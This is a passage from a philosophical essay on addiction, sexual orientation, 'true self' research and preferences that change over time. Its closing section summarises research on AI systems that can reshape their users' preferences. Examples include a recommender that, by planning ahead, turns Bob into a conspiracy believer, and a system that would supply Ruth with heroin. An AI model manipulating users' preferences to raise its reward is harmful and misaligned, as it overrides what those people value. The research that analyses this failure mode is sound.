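Two more cases show that these differences don't always occur together. Frankfurt's willing addict craves a drug and is delighted to crave it. The other is a salesman in a town where men prove their friendship by drinking. He drinks most of a bottle of vodka a day and craves it by noon. His friends admire his capacity, and he has never wondered whether anything is wrong.

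| | Disowns the desire without social pressure? | "Wanting" exceeds liking? | Crowds out other concerns? | A drug created or enlarged it? | Harm apart from punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin user | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gay man | Probably not | Probably not | No, but hiding it may | No | Little or none |
| Willing addict | No | Possibly | Probably | Yes | Probably |
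| Celebrated drinker | Unclear | Possibly not | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The willing addict resembles the heroin user in most respects, but he would choose to keep his desire. His approval of the desire hardly affects whether he is addicted, but it matters a great deal to whether he values the drug. Answering every question about his addiction would therefore only partly settle whether he values it.

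The test removes stigma, but the drinker faces encouragement instead, so a fair version would remove that too. If he moved to a town where nobody cared how much he drank, he might notice that he was drinking alone at noon and dislike it, or he might carry on contentedly. We can't tell which from his present lack of regret, because nothing has ever prompted him to think about his drinking.

### Whether the gay man is wrong about what he wants to want

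The commenter on Wentworth's essay thought that the heroin user is right about what he wants to want and that the gay man is wrong. This requires the gay man to be mistaken about his own mind. Alicorn's reader makes a similar-sounding claim about Larry, but Larry's mistake is about morality. If he wants to do right and thinks that doing right means being attracted to women, then he really does want to be attracted to women.

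People are sometimes wrong about what they want. A student may say for years that she wants to be a doctor, then fail the entrance exam and feel only relief. Her relief is evidence about what she wanted, and we can recognise that without having any opinion about medicine.

Similar evidence could exist for the gay man. Suppose he is in love with a man and wakes one morning feeling nothing for him. If he was right about what he wants to want, he should be glad. If he is frightened and hopes the feeling will come back, he was probably wrong. And if he would want a gay younger brother to stay as he is, provided nobody would ever find out, he probably objects to his own situation and not to the desire.

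A year away from home might be informative too, especially if his wish to change faded while he was away and returned soon after his mother phoned. Fading alone would be weaker evidence, because a heroin user's wish to quit might also fade during a year among friends who use, and few people would conclude that he had never wanted to quit. It would be best to send either man somewhere people neither condemned nor encouraged his desire.

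An observer who wants to avoid assuming the conclusion should put the same questions to both men, decide beforehand which answers would show a mistake, and accept unwelcome answers. Some gay men would be glad to find the attraction gone, would want the same for their brothers, and would still want it gone after 20 years in a tolerant city. The commenter would have to admit that these men are right about what they want to want. Some heroin users may be wrong about what they want to want. A man who tells his wife he longs to be free of his craving, but spends his first morning without it trying to get it back, may not want to lose it.

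It can even be unclear which attitude is the second-order one. Another of Alicorn's readers reversed the description of Larry's case, suggesting that his immediate reaction might be disgust at gay sex, and that his fondness for Ted makes him wish God minded less. On this description, his first-order desire is to avoid gay sex, and on reflection he prefers the side that includes his affection for Ted. An observer who chose between the two descriptions according to which desire Larry ought to keep would be assuming the conclusion.

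### Experiments on the "true self"

The philosopher Joshua Knobe suspects that people routinely rely partly on their own values to decide which side of a person is the real one. His example, which The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) discusses, was Mark Pierpont, a devotee of the ex-gay movement who was attracted to men. Knobe thinks people decide which side of Pierpont is real partly by deciding whether a gay life is worth living. According to a post from the Uehiro Centre at Oxford, the general public tends to choose Pierpont's sexual desire, while most philosophers favour the commitments a person endorses. The writer Noah Millman rejected the choice because he thought that, from Pierpont's own perspective, the desire and the repression both came from him, so the real Pierpont was the one in conflict.

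Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested Knobe's suspicion in three studies. In one, 130 people read about characters who had changed for the better or for the worse, and were more likely to see the character's "true self" in the improvements. In another, 201 people read about changes that either liberals or conservatives would welcome. Liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in changes towards their own values.

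The remaining study, which Knobe describes in *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*, comes closest to the gay man's case. Some participants read about Mark, an evangelical Christian who teaches that homosexuality is a sin and coaches people in resisting it. Mark is attracted to men himself and openly calls this his personal struggle. Other participants read about a different Mark, a secular humanist who teaches that there is nothing wrong with being gay but feels disgust towards gay people. The experimenters asked both groups whether Mark's belief was part of his true self.

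Liberals tended to say that the humanist's belief was part of his true self and that the Christian's was not. Conservatives tended to say the reverse. Neither group consistently preferred reflection to feeling. Each seemed to choose whichever part of Mark it thought was morally good.

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* that observers' moral judgements influence not only their beliefs about a person's "true self" but also what they think the person values, and whether they think the person is happy, weak-willed or blameworthy. This matters for a definition of values because an observer who thinks heroin is bad may conclude that the user doesn't really value it, without having learned anything about the user.

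Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019), in *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, applied this research to addiction in six studies with 3,620 Americans. One of the researchers was Savulescu, who defends the liberal account of addiction. In the first study, 235 people read about a man called Jim who had either become addicted to drugs or recovered, and rated how much he had changed as a person from 0 to 100. They thought he had changed a lot in both cases, but somewhat more when he became addicted (an average of 74) than when he recovered (65).

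Withdrawal and constant thoughts of the drug could explain the difference without any moral judgement. The researchers therefore kept a drug's physical effects the same but told some people it was a medicine and others that it was an addictive drug. The results gave their moral explanation some support but were ambiguous. When the researchers told people how a drug had affected Jim's character, people thought he had changed more if it had made him morally worse than if it had made him morally better. A preregistered study with four new characters had similar results, and also found that people thought moral decline took a character further from his true self.

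These studies are good evidence about why a family might say that a son with an addiction is no longer the person they knew. They are weaker evidence about why people think he doesn't value the drug, since someone who becomes a very different person can also have new values.

### Replications up to 2026

The main findings held up when Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the studies of moral and political changes with 803 Americans, using a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. About 65% of those who read about someone overcoming alcoholism said that the change came from the person's true self, compared with 35% of those who read about someone developing it. The political effect was much stronger than in the original. On a scale up to 9, liberals gave liberal changes an average of 6.1 and conservative ones 4.9, while conservatives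 gave conservative changes 6.6 and liberal ones 5.6. One of the four conservative changes was from homosexuality to heterosexuality.

Lee and Feldman didn't repeat the study about Mark because it involved religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing subject in the US. In August 2026, the entry *Value Judgments and the True Self* in FORRT's database of replications listed theirs as the only replication of the 2014 paper and marked it as successful. Studies with different designs also support the general finding. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found the same tendency among misanthropes and in three cultures that place more emphasis on interdependence.

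But people don't treat everything bad as foreign to a person. Out of four changes of each kind, Lee and Feldman's participants attributed an average of 2.7 good ones to the true self, 2.1 bad ones and 1.5 neutral ones, such as switching between a Mac and a PC. If approval were all that mattered, they should have attributed more neutral changes than bad ones to the true self. When participants had to choose between the true self and a "surface self" learned from others, they were more likely on one item to see a boss's true self in a change for the worse than in a change for the better.

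### Knobe's reversed heroin case

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses this research against philosophers who cite addiction to show that second-order desires matter. In the usual example, Sandra craves heroin but wishes she didn't, and many people think the craving isn't part of her true self. In Knobe's reversed version, Sandra is viscerally averse to heroin but wishes she weren't, because her friends all use it and she wants to fit in. She rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, yet people don't conclude that the aversion isn't part of her true self. Knobe thinks people were responding to heroin rather than to her second-order desire.

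Sandra's two wishes aren't quite alike, though, because in the reversed case she wants to want heroin only as a way to keep her friends. A definition that counts only second-order desires held for their own sake would imply, without relying on any disapproval of heroin, that she values her friends and not heroin.

Knobe has another case that doesn't involve heroin. Sandra is a student who strongly wants to study one subject but always concludes, when she thinks about it, that she ought to study another. She stays up at night reading about the subject she thinks she should drop. Knobe says that most people see this unreflective desire as closer to her true self, which is a problem for the view that reflection always reveals what a person values. But her late-night reading is good evidence that she cares about the subject, and people may be responding to that. The example also doesn't say why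 she thinks she ought to study the other subject. If her parents had chosen it, many people would discount her reflection for that reason, as they do with the gay man.

### What survives if approval explains the intuition

Given these experiments, someone who feels certain that heroin isn't part of the real heroin user, or that love for men is part of the real gay man, can't treat that certainty as evidence of what either man values. Liberals and conservatives read the same description of Mark and formed opposite impressions of his true self. At most one of these impressions can be right, unless "true self" means the part of a person worth encouraging. In that case, the two groups disagree about ethics, and neither has discovered anything about Mark.

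The commenter partly anticipated this by replacing heroin with a disliked fetish. If a desire seemed foreign only because the observer disapproved of it, the commenter should have found the fetish as foreign to the man as the desire for heroin, but didn't. That is only one person's report, and the commenter may disapprove of heroin more strongly than of the fetish. An experiment could ask people who condemn both equally whether they still see a difference.

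Observers may also have a sensible reason to start from what they think is good. Most people in treatment for addiction want to cut down, so someone who hears only that Jim is addicted can reasonably guess that Jim would like to stop. Observers should rely on this guess less as they learn more about Jim. Such a guess can't explain the responses to Mark, since the story describes both sides of his conflict.

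The differences between the two men don't depend on anyone's intuition about true selves. Whether the gay man's wish to change would fade in a tolerant city is a fact about him, and a conservative and a liberal could agree beforehand on what they would expect to see. The same is true of whether the heroin user would still want to quit if his family stopped minding. These facts won't always identify what a person values, as the case of the willing addict shows, but they can be evidence against an observer's first impression.

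Suppose a heroin user's brother and a gay man's brother each say, "This isn't you." They may be equally sincere, but their sincerity is very weak evidence that they are right. The heroin user's brother has a better case if the user has gone back to treatment four times, including twice when nobody else knew he was using. The gay man's brother would need comparable evidence, such as a wish to change that had lasted for years among people who would have been happy for him either way.

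## Whose preferences count when a drug changes them

A heroin user who keeps going back to treatment still wants some of what he wanted before. But the drug could change him so thoroughly that he neither wants to stop nor misses his old life. If his brother pointed out that he used to want something else, he could answer that people change. Becker and Murphy would deny that his tastes had changed at all. Anyone who thinks they did change must decide whether his earlier or later preferences count.

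### Adding up desires or judging a life as a whole

Parfit introduced the example of the harmless addictive drug as an objection to one way of adding up desires. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), he offers the drug to someone who thinks a life goes better the more desires it satisfies, with stronger desires counting for more. Each morning, the drug would give this person a strong desire, which they could then satisfy. They have a mild preference not to be addicted, because they dislike the idea and would have to remember to carry the drug.

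Suppose each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 9, and the lasting wish not to be addicted has a strength of 2 each day. Satisfying the first and frustrating the second leaves a gain of 7 a day, or 2,555 a year. Parfit calls theories that add up desires in this way Summative. They imply that he would do someone a large favour by addicting them and supplying the drug, which he finds implausible.

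Parfit rejects the obvious fix of ignoring any desire that the person would rather not have, because it would imply that great pain isn't bad for the person in it. On his view, being in pain consists in having an experience that one wants not to be having, and people in great pain would prefer not to have that desire. Similarly, a heroin user in withdrawal would rather not have his desire for the nausea to stop, but nobody would conclude that his nausea doesn't matter.

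Parfit instead counts only global preferences, which are about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. The person in his example would prefer not to become addicted and, once addicted, would prefer to be cured. They took the morning desires into account when forming these preferences, so Parfit doesn't count those desires again.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that this works. The person could also consider each morning's injection as a whole, and then the desire for it would seem to be global. And if Parfit is right that pleasure consists in wanting an experience while having it, the injections must be pleasant. The person still wishes not to be addicted, but Heathwood compares this wish to the aversion a severe religious upbringing leaves in someone who regularly enjoys innocent pleasures. He thinks it would be best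 to lose the aversion but, if that isn't possible, better to enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker wish to be without them.

That person is very like the gay man. If the gay man would prefer a life without his attraction, a theory that counts only global preferences gives no weight to his longing for someone he loves, however often he feels it, just as it gives none to the desire for the drug each morning. Parfit could ask what the man would prefer if he knew all the relevant facts, but this brings back the difficulties with informed selves.

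Parfit's example is also easier than many real cases, because the person prefers not to be addicted both before and after becoming addicted. Frankfurt's willing addict may have preferred a sober life before he first took the drug, but he now prefers his life as an addict. Both preferences are global, so Parfit's distinction can't determine which one counts.

### Ratings before and after dependence

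Suppose that before she has ever taken heroin, a woman called Ruth rates a sober life 10 and a life of using heroin 2. After she becomes dependent, she rates the sober life 3 and the using life 8, and she is content with the change. There are at least three ways to compare the two lives:

| Whose ratings count | Sober life | Using life | Better life | Better life if the 8 becomes 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
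| Ruth's before dependence | 10 | 2 | Sober | Sober |
| Ruth's after dependence | 3 | 8 | Using | Using |
| Ruth's while living each life | 10 | 8 | Sober | Using |

The last row uses sober Ruth's 10 for the sober life and dependent Ruth's 8 for the dependent life, because each score comes from the Ruth who would be living that life. If a purer supply raised the 8 to 12, only this row's result would change. So if we judge each life by how Ruth feels while living it, a drug that made her enthusiastic enough would be worth starting.

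Still, Parfit has a good reason for looking at the preferences a person would have in each life. He imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* and never regretting it, though he would never have regretted going to a party instead. If only his actual preferences counted, each evening would have been better than the other. Similarly, if only Ruth's actual preferences counted, she would be right whichever she chose, staying sober or starting the drug. Parfit suggests comparing how strong the preferences would be. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, the play gives him the better evening.

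The comparison in the last row assumes that Ruth's numbers mean the same thing before and after. That is a large assumption, because dependence might change how she uses the scale as well as what she cares about.

The rule "keep your present preferences" doesn't need this assumption. It protects sober Ruth, who rates heroin far below her present life. But if a clinic offers treatment to dependent Ruth, under the same rule she should refuse, by 8 to 3. Wentworth similarly remarks that people want to avoid having their values overwritten, but afterwards have no particular reason to undo it.

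Going by later preferences has the opposite fault. Under this rule, Ruth should start using heroin because she will be glad she did. Once she is dependent, she should recover because she will be glad of that too, assuming recovery would restore her old ratings. The rule justifies any change that makes a person approve of it afterwards. Judging each life by how Ruth feels while living it at least gives the same answer whether or not she has already started. If her life on heroin rates 8, she shouldn't start, and should stop if she has, whereas if it rates 12, she should start and carry on.

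### Whether an unwilling user is different

Suppose dependent Ruth still feels drawn to the two lives at strengths of 3 and 8, but hates this and wants her old ratings back. The rule "keep your present preferences" no longer clearly rules out treatment, because one of her present preferences is to have different ones. Sober Ruth has no matching wish to want heroin, so becoming addicted and recovering are no longer symmetrical.

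It breaks because of Ruth's wish, not because heroin caused the change. In Knobe's reversed case, Sandra's second-order desire favoured heroin. The gay man may feel drawn to a life with a man with a strength of 10 and to marriage with a woman with a strength of 2, and wish the strengths were reversed. If his wish decided the matter, reversing them would count as recovery.

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but also strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. Friedman suggests that she might be more autonomous if she acted on the disobedient desire and tried to revise the other one. If Friedman is right, Ruth's second-order desire isn't enough to justify her recovery. We also need a reason to trust that desire, such as evidence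 that Ruth would still have it if nobody disapproved of her. Nor can this kind of desire justify recovery for a willing user, who doesn't mind wanting the drug.

### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Another approach is to ask whether the way a preference arose discredits it. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, calls preferences like this adaptive, meaning that people form them by adjusting what they want to what they think they can get. He used the idea against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. They would have to say that keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them.

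Becoming addicted doesn't fit this description very well. Ruth didn't start craving heroin because a sober life had become unavailable, and as Colburn notes, Elster treats addiction as a separate mechanism. But sour grapes may partly explain why her rating of the sober life fell from 10 to 3. Suppose her children now live with their father, and she says she never cared much for family life. If she believes this only because she thinks she can't get her family back, the 3 is poor evidence of how much she values a sober life. It would be sensible to arrange some visits with her children before asking her to rate it again.

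The idea helps more with the gay man. In a hostile town, he may decide that love between men is shallow because he has no hope of finding it. This casts doubt on his rejection of the desire but not on the desire itself.

Colburn thinks adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because their causes are covert, meaning that people couldn't keep these preferences if they knew the real explanation for them. The fox presumably couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he realised he thought so only because they were too high. Forming unconsciously isn't enough to make a preference covert in this sense, since most people don't deliberately make themselves hungry or sleepy. On this account, Ruth's craving doesn't undermine her autonomy, because she can know exactly how heroin produced it and crave heroin anyway. Her opinion of family life may undermine it, if she couldn't hold that opinion while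 knowing what caused it.

Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning, in which people knowingly shape their wants to fit their limits. Much of recovery is like this. A man who has learned that he can't drink moderately may take up evening classes at the hour he used to go to the pub, hoping to stop missing it. Elster begins his chapter with the prayer that Alcoholics Anonymous uses, which asks for serenity to accept what one can't change. So his view gives no general objection to recovery, even though the man adapts his preferences to his circumstances, and its objection to addiction must rest on something other than such adaptation.

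### Choosing between selves who disagree

Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers someone who would prefer being single if they married and being married if they stayed single. Bykvist argues that what is prudent depends only on how people feel about a life while leading it. This corresponds to the last row of Ruth's table, so she should avoid heroin, or recover from it, if she would rate the using life 8. If she would rate it 12, Bykvist's approach seems to favour heroin in both cases.

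Heathwood accepts a similar conclusion about well-being. He imagines that a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career. None of it appeals to you, and you could never go back. But a "complacency pill", an idea he takes from Bricker's *Prudence* (1980), would gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. Heathwood thinks you would be better off accepting, because the new life would satisfy far more of the desires you would have while living it. He says he would refuse anyway and that refusing doesn't seem irrational, but he leaves open what would make it rational.

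One answer is that people care about particular things, not about satisfying their desires in general. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that if someone would rather honour their present attachments, taking a pill that changed those attachments could be worse for them, even if it made them happier over their lifetime. Sober Ruth loves her children, and she could reasonably be horrified to learn that on heroin she would rate her life 12 and hardly think of them.

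The gay man could face the same offer. Suppose he would rate a life with the man he loves 10, but after taking the pill he would rate a celibate life 12. Heathwood's view implies that the pill would be good for him. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that he values celibacy now, and a brother who slipped the pill into his coffee would be overriding what he values.

A person can also prefer a life in which he feels worse. Suppose a man would rate his life +2 while using heroin and rate being sober +5. In his first months of sobriety he is miserable and rates his life −1, but he rates going back to heroin −4. He prefers sobriety whichever life he leads, so sobriety seems better for him. Yet the life on heroin seems good for him, because he likes it while living it, and the sober life seems bad because he dislikes it. These judgments conflict, since a good life can't be worse than a bad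 one. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, warns that this kind of incoherence can arise when preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. Judging the man's life over a longer period would help if his mood improved after a year, but his mood might not improve.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to the subject while deciding whether to adopt a child. He explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that his present values might favour staying childless, while his values as a parent might favour having a child. He proposes that people choose by a weighted average of what their different selves want. If Ruth gives her sober and dependent selves equal weight, the sober life scores (10 + 3) / 2 = 6.5 and the using life scores (2 + 8) / 2 = 5. Sober Ruth should therefore stay sober, and dependent Ruth should recover. If dependent Ruth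 rated the using life 12 instead of 8, its average would rise to 7, so sober Ruth should start using and dependent Ruth should continue.

The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose Ruth always gives 0.7 to her current self and 0.3 to the other:

| Who is choosing | Sober life | Using life |
|---|---|---|
| Sober Ruth | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 |
| Dependent Ruth | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 |

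Sober Ruth refuses heroin and dependent Ruth refuses treatment, as they did when only present preferences counted. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that people who reassess their weights at each decision could make inconsistent plans. They also doubt that the weights are separate from the ratings. When sober Ruth rates a life of heroin use a 2, she may already have considered that she would be happy living it.

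### Transformative experience and aspiration

Sober Ruth's 2 may also be partly a guess. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. Someone who has never had one can't imagine their way to knowing how much they would value being a parent. Paul suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover what that life is like and who they would become.

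By this standard, Ruth can refuse heroin simply because she doesn't want to find out. A more curious person might want to, and Paul's question gives that person little protection. But much of the case against heroin doesn't depend on knowing what the high feels like. Ruth can learn from other people how often users overdose or lose touch with their children.

Recovery is usually less of an unknown, because most users remember being sober. Someone who started at 14 and is now 35 doesn't remember being a sober adult. They would have to choose that life without knowing what it is like, and their current preferences might be a poor guide to whether they would enjoy it.

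In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard is more hopeful about choices like this, arguing that people can rationally work towards values they only partly have. A student bored by classical music may take a course in it because she suspects there is something worth hearing, though she can't yet fully say what. Her reasons improve as she learns. Recovery often resembles this, as with the man who kept having lunch with his sister until he looked forward to it.

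People rarely aspire to addiction in this sense. Most people who become dependent wanted pleasure, company or relief, and weren't trying to learn to value dependence. Callard's account therefore separates a typical recovery from a typical addiction better than any rule about whose ratings to use. It helps less with the gay man who joins a programme that promises to change his sexual orientation, because he is also working towards a value he doesn't fully have. To say he is making a mistake, we would need to think that the programme's ideal holds no value for him to discover, which his neighbours would deny.

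### Whether puberty is a legitimate change and addiction is not

A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* called sexual desire at puberty a "legal" change of values and heroin addiction an "illegal" one, but gave no reason for the difference beyond the brain's ability to recognise it. Most people would agree about both examples, so the difference is worth explaining.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that a person's values can change from within or because of outside forces. Puberty is an example of the first kind of change, and heroin can cause the second. But dementia also comes from within, and people don't usually regard its effects on someone's values as a change of mind. An antidepressant comes from outside, yet it may restore a woman's interest in her friends.

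Consent gives the wrong answer. Nobody agrees to go through puberty, while many people choose to try heroin, some of them knowing the risk.

Judging a change by whether the person approves of it might work better. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. Puberty presumably passes this test, since most adults are glad to have gone through it, and unwilling addiction fails. But willing addiction also passes, and a drug or a manipulator could produce the approval directly. Pettigrew therefore suggests a stricter test, that people approve both before and after. Addiction fails this test because sober Ruth doesn't approve of becoming addicted. But puberty would also fail for many nine-year-olds, who find the idea of kissing revolting and would refuse puberty if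 asked. Treating a contented user would fail too, even if she was grateful later.

Research on dementia suggests a better answer. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes Mr Amato, who used to think privacy essential to living with dignity but now walks around his care home half undressed and doesn't seem to mind. Franklin-Hall argues that a former value can still matter to someone's interests if they have lost the ability to understand and reflect on it, because they haven't revised the value and it remains their last real judgement on the question. If they can still understand why they held it and now reject it, they have changed their mind.

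A 15-year-old boy can remember why he used to find kissing disgusting, and now thinks he was wrong. Whether addiction is like this depends on the person. Between cravings, most users can probably explain what they used to love about their work or their families. If Ruth can do this, and still prefers heroin after thinking about it calmly over several months, her old ratings have no special authority. If every attempt to think about her old life turns into planning the next dose, she is more like Mr Amato, and her family has some reason to go by what she used to care about. This extends Franklin-Hall's argument from dementia to addiction, though craving, unlike dementia, comes and goes.

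The standard doesn't require anyone to approve of the new desire. The gay man's attraction leaves him able to consider his earlier opinions. His upbringing is more likely to have limited his reflection, if he learned to stop thinking whenever the subject came up.

It also allows for the way people acquire most of their values. Another commenter on the same post imagined a small child whose friends believe in hard, dutiful work, so the child starts to feel good about being dutiful. The same child might have grown up to love intellectual problems if their parents had encouraged puzzles instead. The child chose neither upbringing and couldn't have judged between them, but the adult can notice where the love of duty came from and decide whether to keep it.

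### A formal model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues studied these questions because an AI system that serves people's preferences may also be able to change them. Designers often model such a system as a Markov decision process. The system observes the state of the world and chooses an action, which leads to a new state with some probability, and a fixed function assigns a reward to each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

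- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, including anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person in cognitive state θ would assign to that step.

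A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal for a cognitive state θ if no other policy has a higher expected total of R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach. Ruth's situation is normatively ambiguous because sober Ruth and dependent Ruth would want different things from a system that could supply heroin.

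In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to seeing the theories. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who assigns 100 to seeing more. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the rewards Bob assigns at the start of each step. Over two steps, leaving him alone totals 20 and showing him the theories totals −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone totals 30 and showing him the theories totals 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

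The numbers can't show whether this is wrong. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same structure, in which Diana is lying tired on the sofa and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she's tired. Many people would see Diana's case more favourably than Bob's. If they are right, no formula that uses only the numbers and the structure can give the right answer in both cases. The same numbers could also describe a case about heroin, with the system as either a dealer or a clinic.

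Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give the system:

| Objective | How it evaluates the system's behaviour | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | Ignores everything they wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
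| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences they would have developed without the system | Can't help them improve on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system must leave preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often allows very little action |
| Myopic reward | By present preferences, looking only one step ahead | Can still influence people, and plans badly |
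| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could have must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Initial, final and real-time reward roughly match the three rows of Ruth's table. Privileged reward includes the idea of relying on an informed self. ParetoUD also rules out a policy if another acceptable policy is better by one set of preferences and no worse by any other. Carroll and colleagues found that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious. They used simple invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would in practice.

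One surprising failure is that a system designed to satisfy only a person's initial preferences can still change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because his new preferences don't count.

Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where a system can permanently change a person from one set of preferences to another, a system maximizing real-time reward will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the change leads to a higher average reward. Suppose sober Ruth assigns 10 to each sober year and 2 to her first year on heroin, and heroin then changes her preferences permanently. If she assigns 12 to each later year on heroin, five years on heroin total 50, the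 same as five sober years. Six years on heroin total 62, compared with 60 for six sober years, so a system planning six years ahead would give her heroin. If she instead assigns 8 to each later year, any number of years on heroin totals less than the same number of sober years, so the system would not give it to her.

Sober Ruth might try to prevent this by assigning −1,000 to the first year. But dependent Ruth could then raise her own numbers, and Carroll and colleagues see no natural end to this. They think real-time reward requires comparisons between earlier and later selves that may not be justified.

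ParetoUD avoids those comparisons by giving each set of preferences a veto. It would stop a system from giving sober Ruth heroin, and from treating her once she was dependent and content. If she preferred sobriety while dependent, her preferences would agree with her earlier ones and treatment could go ahead. Whether the system allows treatment therefore depends on whether it has recorded her preferences correctly.

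Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that current methods of learning a person's reward function tend to mix preferences with cravings, moods and mistaken beliefs. Their model also has no direct way to express a preference about which preferences to have, and they suggest adding one. Without that addition, a system that learned Ruth's ratings from what she sought out each day could record 3 for sobriety and 8 for heroin whether she loved the habit or hated it.
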